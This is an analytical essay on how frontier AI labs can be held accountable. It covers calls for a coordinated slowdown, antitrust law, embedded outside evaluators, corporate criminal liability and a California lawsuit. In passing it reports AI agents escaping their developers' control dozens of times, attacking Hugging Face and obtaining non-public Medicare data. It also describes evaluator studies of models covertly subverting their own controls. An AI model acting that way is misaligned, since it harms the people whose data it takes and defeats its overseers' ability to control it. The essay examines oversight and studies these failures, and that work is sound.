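A more serious worry is that a chief executive could welcome Young's account. If everyone is responsible and the task is to look forward, he need not answer for anything he has already done. Anthropic's phrase "collective action problem" could also be used to avoid answering for past actions.

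Young anticipated part of this. She meant her model to supplement ordinary blame, which still applies to anyone who does something plainly wrong. She also thought people's duties differ with their power, privileges, interest in change and ability to act together. By those measures, a lab's chief executive has far greater duties than a data labeller in Nairobi.

That makes the powerful person's task larger, but it leaves open what happens if he ignores it. Martha Nussbaum raised this problem in her foreword to Young's book, arguing that someone who has a duty to help change a structure and does nothing for years is eventually to blame for those years. She seems right, because a duty that nobody could ever be blamed for neglecting is hardly a duty. Maeve McKeown goes further in *With Power Comes Responsibility* (2024). She distinguishes three kinds of injustice: those that nobody is in a position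 to end, those that powerful agents could end but don't, and those that powerful agents deliberately keep going. She thinks these agents are to blame in the last two cases.

Young's account therefore fits the people around the labs better than the labs themselves. A single shopper has no noticeable effect on the clothing trade, but a frontier lab is one of only a handful, and its rivals watch it closely. Anthropic's executives cannot claim they did not know about the structure, because they described it accurately in their own policy. They also helped to build it when they founded another competitor. They can reasonably say that they cannot change the rules alone, but in that case they have a duty to try to change them with others.

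### The July letter and Amodei's essay

Employees made the first attempt to slow automated AI development with *Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 letter with more than 1,300 signatories, about 30 percent of whom worked at OpenAI. The signatories were an unorganised group spread across rival companies, so the letter is close to what Young had in mind. Like most such efforts, it was weak because the signatories could ask for a slower race but could not slow it without their employers.

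In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), published on 12 September, Amodei adopted the letter's phrase and linked to its website. He gave two reasons for changing his mind. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer because it was increasingly helping to build its own successors. The second was that OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face showed him what a more capable swarm of AI agents might do. He feared that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm could take over the entire internet.

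He had thought calls for a pause in 2023 made little sense, because researchers would not have known what to do with the time. The models were too weak to deceive anyone or carry out attacks, so studying them for those dangers would have been like studying human psychology in bacteria. Current models show such behaviour, and he thought an extra year or two of work on them could greatly reduce the risk.

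Amodei proposed that outside evaluators work inside each lab, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on speed, and that democratic governments seek agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to admitting the evaluators. He stressed that "pacing" did not mean halting training or technical progress.

Sam Altman agreed that the industry needed to pace frontier development and matched the pledge on evaluators. He had already told OpenAI's staff that the company was open to slowing down but that he worried its competitors would not coordinate, according to Devor's *Anthropic CEO calls for global AI slowdown to prevent internet ‘swarm’ threat*. A player in the two-lab game reasons the same way. By then, though, OpenAI had paused some of its own training after the attack on Hugging Face. Elon Musk also supported Amodei, but he said that research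 was unlikely to slow, though companies could hold new capabilities back from the public (Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*). Holding back finished models protects the public from misuse but does little about models that help build their successors inside a lab.

Governments were less receptive. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins". The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called the proposal an attempt to hold back China and preserve an American monopoly. The charge had some basis, because Amodei also wanted to keep advanced chips from China. Each government's answer implies a high *s* for its own country, and so does Amodei's insistence that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first.

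### Antitrust law

American competition law makes a joint slowdown harder. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids competitors from agreeing to restrict trade, for instance by producing less. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* explains that a court could treat a promise between labs to develop models more slowly as an agreement to restrict output or slow innovation. An existing law on joint research would protect the labs only partly.

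Amodei therefore wrote that the government would "need to issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission, replied that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for regulation and an antitrust exemption together, because the regulation could keep new rivals out. OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, saw no need for a waiver and said OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had already been working together on safety for several weeks. The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* reports all three statements.

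Part of this dispute comes from treating the sharing of safety information and agreements on the pace of development as the same activity. Labs can probably tell each other about a newly discovered attack or a flaw in their tests. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* compares this to a 2014 policy statement in which American regulators accepted the sharing of technical information about cyber threats. Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, likewise said that real collaboration on safety needs no exemption. But the 2014 policy does not settle whether labs may agree on how fast to develop models or when to release them. Sharing information about threats is useful but does not reduce the temptation to race. An agreement on speed could remove that temptation, but it carries the legal risk.

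Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, reports that by 20 September four consumers had sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's company SpaceXAI for allegedly agreeing to slow AI down. They based their complaint on the companies' public statements. By early October, according to Koenig (2026), in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, AI companies had asked both Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. This exemption would go well beyond a waiver covering only conversations.

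Congress could avoid much of the difficulty by setting a speed limit itself, because companies that obey a law are not making a private agreement. In the two-lab game, a penalty of just over 1 for racing would make a selfish lab careful. The penalty would have to be higher for a lab that was sure its own lead was good for the world, so legislators should not assume that a smaller penalty would be enough for well-meaning companies.

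### The charge of self-interest

Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an antitrust exemption a ruse. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the smaller AI company Cohere, objected that a few commercially aligned companies should not write the rules behind the exemption. The political scientist Dave Karpf, in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives drive a race to the bottom. But he observes that Anthropic was ahead of its competitors and preparing to go public when it asked everyone to slow down. A leading company benefits from any rule that keeps its competitors from overtaking it.

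Karpf's argument holds even if Amodei's concern is genuine, because it would still be a bad idea to let the leading company decide how fast its rivals may go.

In his November essay, Amodei opposed letting a federal law override stricter state laws in most areas, and he said that obeying AI legislation should not shield a company from lawsuits. A company that only wanted comfortable rules would probably have asked for the opposite on both points. Other parts of his plan would suit Anthropic well, such as audits that a rich company can afford more easily than a new one. As with the OpenAI employees' letter supporting Altman in 2023, it is hard to tell how much comes from conscience and how much from self-interest.

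### What had followed by December

Anthropic took new steps alongside the November essay. The company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to protect it better against theft and improve its alignment. It had also paused the general release of new frontier models. It would wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using that model for research on making future models more capable. Amodei asked Congress to require every frontier lab to wait 60 to 90 days. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) adds that dozens of engineers had moved from improving capabilities to safety, security and related work, and that more than 100 other employees were following.

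The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), finds the 14-day wait absurdly short. He imagines that once AI can improve itself, it might take six more generations of Anthropic's models to become dangerously capable. Six 14-day waits would add at most 84 days, while six waits of 60 to 90 days would add 12 to 18 months, which at least approaches the extra year or two that Amodei wanted in September. Both gains would be smaller in practice, because people and older models would keep working during the waits.

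Outsiders also have trouble checking the delay. The blog post *Same Song, New Ticker*, on Tech Trenches, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule and that Anthropic alone decides when its safety work is good enough. The company had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in October, in its share sale documents, which described its safety measures as a risk to revenue. The blogger accepts that there was some delay, since a false statement in those documents could have serious legal consequences. Anthropic kept selling new products in the meantime. Its shares rose about 8 percent in early trading on the day of the essay, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, though index funds also had to buy them that day.

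No rival appears to have matched the delay. A few hours after Amodei's essay, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed flexible limits on how much smarter than people a superintelligence could become, a different and more distant idea. Google had released four Gemini 4 models since mid-October, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" when the leading American labs are rarely more than a few months apart.

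If he is right about that, Anthropic gave up a fair part of its lead without waiting for anyone else, though in February it had refused to promise this kind of delay in a close race. So a company near the front could still pause, at least briefly, despite competition. That makes "the others would have carried on" a weaker excuse for the next release than it seemed when Anthropic rewrote its policy.

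## Outside evaluators and legal liability: changing what the company must do

Nobody outside Anthropic could have ordered it to delay its next model. People who want more control over frontier labs mostly propose putting outside experts inside them or holding the companies accountable in court. OpenAI faced both on 16 November 2026, when California's attorney general sued it over the attack on Hugging Face and the company announced agreements with four evaluators.

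### What OpenAI's evaluators may see and publish

An embedded evaluator is an outside expert who works temporarily inside a company and sees material the company keeps from the public. Outside reviews used to happen mostly just before a release. Some evaluators think that is too late to catch behaviour that appears in training or internal use, according to Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos para detectar si sus modelos de IA intentan* (2026).

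OpenAI promises access to "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", in a statement quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. These include source code, training data, monitoring systems and models saved at different points in training.

| Evaluator | What it examines | Length | What it may publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Four months | Two reports, subject to redaction |
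| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Not announced | Its findings, subject to redaction |
| Transluce | The quality of the alignment tests that OpenAI runs after training | Six weeks | Nothing about models that only OpenAI's staff use |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Not announced | General findings, though it works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

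Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six looking for "subversion", a model's attempts to weaken its own alignment or controls, or those of its successors. The team will check whether training rewards subversion, whether tests can provoke it, whether it has happened during internal use, and whether OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it.

OpenAI may withhold information if sharing it would be technically impractical, create a security risk or expose intellectual property. It may also ask Apollo to redact the evidence behind a conclusion but, in the wording thezvi quotes, "not simply because a finding is unfavorable". Apollo can then explain how the redaction affects its conclusions.

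The rule on conversations is stricter. Apollo cannot publish what an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it another way. Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitoring tool was off for a week in August. Apollo can report this if it can see the gap in the logs. If it can't, and OpenAI won't confirm the story, Apollo can say only that OpenAI declined to confirm something, and how that limits its conclusions.

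### How close this comes to an employee's access

Sam Altman promised in September that evaluators would have "employee-like access". Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, who points out that none of the evaluators can read OpenAI's Slack, where its staff talk to one another. Apollo may talk freely only to employees on an approved list. If anyone else approaches Apollo, it must involve OpenAI before discussing anything of substance.

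That rule would have mattered before the attack on Hugging Face, when two employees reportedly warned executives that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. An on-site evaluator would have been an obvious person to tell next, but under the November terms, employees who were not on the list could have told one only with the company's knowledge.

The four reviews are also narrow in scope. METR had asked to study internal incidents such as the Hugging Face attack, but its first assessment covers a single training run. thezvi notes that no evaluator will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules.

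OpenAI replies that no standards for this kind of work exist yet, that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. A pilot can reasonably start small. Tomek Korbak, one of the three safety researchers OpenAI had fired, called the September promise "an awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to walk back. Korbak has a grievance, but anyone can see the gap by comparing the promise with the terms.

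The dispute continued in December. In Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026), Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, complains that OpenAI has reduced the assessment to part of one model's training. OpenAI's research chief, Mark Chen, answers that Meinke misrepresented the original plan, that this part is the company's largest reinforcement learning run so far, and that Apollo can ask for more. Neither has identified a request that OpenAI refused. Nightingale expects Apollo will probably have to report that it could not reach a conclusion.

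Anthropic has come closer to the promise, though only with one evaluator. Six METR employees have Anthropic computers, office space and roughly the same access as its own risk assessment teams, according to *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters report on NDTV. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto their findings, and METR may publicly dispute any redaction. SecureBio, which is reviewing Anthropic's work on chemical and biological weapons, sees much less and needs approval to publish. Earlier that week, Reuters reported that both companies had wanted significant control over what reviewers could say.

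### Reporting without a power to stop

None of these published terms lets an evaluator halt a training run, delay a release or order a repair. Transluce may come closest to a release decision early in 2027, when it hopes to study how OpenAI uses test results to decide whether a model is ready, but it would not take part in the decision.

A report can still change what a company does. An executive who releases a model after a published warning can't plead ignorance later, and a regulator or customer can cite the warning. But Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) concedes that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if the findings have little influence on decisions. OpenAI could give the findings more influence by agreeing in advance to suspend internal use of a model until it had answered an adverse finding in writing. That would be a smaller concession than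 giving the evaluator a veto, and safer if the evaluator is wrong.

The companies also choose who evaluates them, so an evaluator that hopes for another contract has a reason to be lenient. The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined, though it would be unfair to infer bias from a rejected offer.

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories used to choose and pay their own pollution auditors, provides good evidence of this problem. In a study published in 2013, Esther Duflo and colleagues randomly assigned auditors to about half of a group of factories, paid them from a common fund and rechecked some of their readings. Those auditors were about 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard, and the factories then reduced their pollution. A judgement about a model's hidden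 aims is harder to recheck than a chimney reading, but a common fund could still choose and pay the evaluators instead of the labs.

### How courts find a company at fault

A court can order a company to change, but in a criminal case it first needs a rule for treating someone's conduct or state of mind as the company's. American federal courts use a broad rule. Since a 1909 Supreme Court decision about railway rebates, a company can be guilty because of what an ordinary employee did on the job, if the employee acted at least partly to benefit the company.

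English courts traditionally looked only at people senior enough to be the company's "directing mind". In 1971 the House of Lords decided that a Tesco shop manager was too junior to count as part of it. He had failed to notice that customers were paying more than the advertised price for washing powder. This rule favours large companies because their senior managers are furthest from the work.

The ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* capsized off Zeebrugge in 1987 because it had sailed with its bow doors open, and 193 people died. The crewman who should have closed the doors was asleep. Captains had asked for a warning light on the bridge, but managers had dismissed the idea. An official inquiry found the company "infected with the disease of sloppiness" from top to bottom, yet the manslaughter prosecution collapsed because no one senior enough was individually guilty.

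Australia's Criminal Code deals with such cases more directly. A company can be at fault because its board or a senior manager authorised or permitted an offence, because its "corporate culture" encouraged or tolerated the offence, or because it failed to maintain a culture that required people to obey the law. The Code defines corporate culture as an attitude, policy, rule, course of conduct or practice within the company or the relevant part of it.

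For offences of negligence, the Code allows a court to add together the conduct of several employees, even if none of them was negligent alone. Evidence of such negligence can include a failure to provide "adequate systems for conveying relevant information to relevant persons". This closely matches Marlow, where the tester knew about the wrong doses and the sales staff knew about the hospitals. But prosecutors have seldom used the Code's culture provisions, so the reach of those provisions is uncertain.

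### The Medicare breach and the California lawsuit

OpenAI's models obtained non-public data from Australian government websites in June 2026, according to California's complaint, described in IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). One of the websites was a portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme.

It would be hard to convict OpenAI of hacking the portal even under the Australian Code. The offence of unauthorised access to restricted data requires someone to intend the access and know that it is unauthorised, and nobody at OpenAI seems to have intended the access. The Code also attributes to a company the acts of its employees, officers and authorised representatives, and an AI agent is none of these. A prosecutor would have to start from something a person did, such as approving the test.

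An offence of negligence would fit better. One OpenAI team had noticed AI agents reaching the internet in late May. If the same weakness led to the Medicare breach, OpenAI's failure to pass this on to whoever ran the tests would be close to the kind of evidence the Code describes.

California's case is civil and avoids much of this difficulty. Attorney General Rob Bonta alleges unfair competition and public nuisance, neither of which requires him to identify a person who meant harm. He still blames the company's character. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* quotes him calling the attack "the predictable result of an internal culture at OpenAI" that puts growth before safety. According to the complaint, OpenAI lost control of its AI agents more than 80 times, a figure the company reported to the state.

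OpenAI replied that Bonta was singling it out over a problem that every major lab has identified. That is a fair complaint about whom he chose to sue, but it could backfire as a defence, because OpenAI should have expected a problem common to every lab, unless the others discovered it only afterwards.

Bonta is seeking $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If 80 losses of control each counted as one violation by each of the two named defendants, the total would be $400,000, a very small sum for OpenAI. But California courts can also count misleading statements separately, and in 2022 an appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson on that basis. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that Bonta also wants OpenAI to surrender profits from the practices and wants a judge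 to order changes. Such an order could require OpenAI to monitor its tests. No court has ruled on the allegations.

### Fining companies or charging individuals

A fine often hurts people who had no part in the wrong. Shareholders lose money, and managers may respond by dismissing staff or raising prices. Fines may also be too small to deter, as the law professor John Coffee argued in a 1981 article. If a lab gains $100 million by skipping a safeguard and has a 1 in 20 chance of getting caught, only a fine above $2 billion would make skipping it unprofitable on average. The European Union's AI Act caps fines for general-purpose models at 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a lab with a turnover of $50 billion would pay at most $1.5 billion.

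A convicted executive cannot pass a prison sentence on to shareholders. American food and drug law goes unusually far in holding executives criminally liable. In *United States v. Park* (1975), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a supermarket chain's president over rats in a warehouse. He had told subordinates to deal with them, but the Court held him responsible because he had the authority to prevent the problem. He was fined $250. A similar rule for frontier labs would apply to the executive who decided which tests to monitor.

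Without such a rule, prosecutors tend to charge whoever left the clearest record. An engineer's advice to continue a test is logged under her name, while an executive's choice of priorities may be spread over months of meetings. Companies can also choose a scapegoat in advance. The criminologist John Braithwaite, who interviewed pharmaceutical executives for a 1984 book, heard of companies with a "vice-president responsible for going to jail". In 2023, the judge who sentenced Uber's former security chief, Joe Sullivan, to probation for covering up a data breach remarked that the former chief executive had faced no charges.

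Philip Pettit's *Responsibility Incorporated* (2007) argues for holding companies responsible as well as the individuals in them. It discusses the *Herald of Free Enterprise* ferry disaster, where the blame that individuals bore fell short of the harm. If the law recognised only individual guilt, people would have an incentive to organise themselves so that nobody was guilty enough to punish. Pettit also compares organisations to teenagers, whom parents treat as responsible partly to help them become responsible. A company that expects to answer for its conduct likewise has a reason to develop the procedures that make it fit to be held responsible.

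The comparison is attractive, but a company can also respond to blame by producing better paperwork. To guard against this, Braithwaite and Brent Fisse proposed in 1993 that a court require the company to investigate itself, identify who was responsible at every level and reform its procedures, and punish it heavily if it did this badly. The company has the best access to the facts, and the threat of punishment gives it a reason not to blame only one junior employee. Applied to OpenAI, the method would produce the names and decisions missing from its account of the Hugging Face attack.

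The evidence on deterrence is mixed. In 2016, Natalie Schell-Busey and colleagues combined 58 studies of corporate crime and found the most consistent effects where authorities used several measures together, such as inspections and penalties. Punishment alone had less reliable effects.

Damage to a company's reputation can partly substitute for a fine, but how much depends on who was harmed. Jonathan Karpoff and colleagues found in 2008 that American companies caught misstating their accounts lost over seven times as much through damaged reputations as through legal penalties. In a 2005 study of companies that broke environmental laws, Karpoff and other colleagues found that the fall in share value roughly matched the legal penalties, so almost none of it came from lost reputation. Investors and customers seem to punish a company much more for cheating them than for harming strangers. The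 patients whose data sat behind the Medicare portal were strangers to a lab's investors and customers, so a lab may lose little from such a breach unless the law penalizes it.

### Binding rules, the Accord and Anthropic's draft bill

The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission demand documents, evaluate a general-purpose model itself or through independent experts, and require a company to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Commission can also fine a company for refusing access. These powers mainly concern models offered on the European market. It is much less certain that they apply to a research model that a company never intends to release, like the one mostly responsible for the attack on Hugging Face.

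Illinois law requires frontier developers to undergo independent audits. By contrast, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which leading AI companies signed with President Trump in September 2026, is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court. The signatories promised to work with outside auditors or evaluators. This is a lower standard than Altman's because it does not specify that evaluators get the same access as an employee. OpenAI says its November agreements support the promise.

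A federal law could bind every American lab, and Anthropic reportedly circulated a draft of one in private. As the podcast host Rob Wiblin describes the draft, only the Commerce Secretary could ask for a halt to training, and only in one federal court in Washington. The government would have to show an imminent risk, explain how and when the model could cause a catastrophe, and prove that nothing less restrictive would work. The judge would owe the regulator no deference. Each order would expire after 45 days, so the government would have to prove its case about four times to stop a model for six months.

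The draft would also have barred states from requiring safety plans, independent evaluations and incident reports, which would have undone most of the laws in California, Illinois and New York. It listed halting a dangerous model among the powers states would lose, though a drafting error left that clause unconnected to the rest. Wiblin doubts that even a credible 10 percent chance of human extinction next year would clearly count as "present or impending" under the bill.

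Wiblin accepts that Anthropic had reason to fear broad federal discretion, because officials hostile to the company could use it to extract political concessions. That fear explains the high standard of proof better than it explains taking power away from the states. He suggests letting state attorneys general petition the same court, which would keep the judge as a safeguard without leaving enforcement to one official.

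Anthropic's head of federal affairs published a long defence, and Dario Amodei conceded that the company could have handled the matter better, attributing the problem to communication. Anthropic said it would rewrite the provisions on state law so that states could set standards for evaluators and require kill switches. By Wiblin's account, it had not offered to let states themselves halt training or deployment. This account of Anthropic's reply is also second-hand, from a critic.

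### Whether outside pressure is enough

Wiblin's broader claim is that staff, journalists and informed critics have achieved a remarkable amount with modest effort. Anthropic's promise to revise its bill is one example. Another is the end of OpenAI's gagging agreements in 2024, which took one former employee, one reporter and a few days, so pressure can also work faster than a legislature.

The obvious objection is that it depends on goodwill, and Wiblin partly concedes this. He credits the results partly to people inside the companies who want to do right, and partly to managers' fear of losing staff who decide that they work for the bad guys. Google's staff protested against classified military work in 2026 and won no concessions, probably because losing a few of them hurt the company less than refusing the Pentagon would have. The record also looks better than it was, because people remember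 victories more easily than campaigns that nobody noticed.

Public pressure works best on companies that care what their critics think. If Anthropic makes concessions after online criticism and a less sensitive rival ignores the same criticism, the critics have slowed only the more responsive company, whereas a law can bind both.

However, criticism and law can reinforce each other. Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled the public about the safety of its testing, so promises a company made to satisfy its critics can become evidence against it in court. Altman's words about employee-like access could one day be used this way. The drawback is that careful lawyers will advise future chief executives to promise less.
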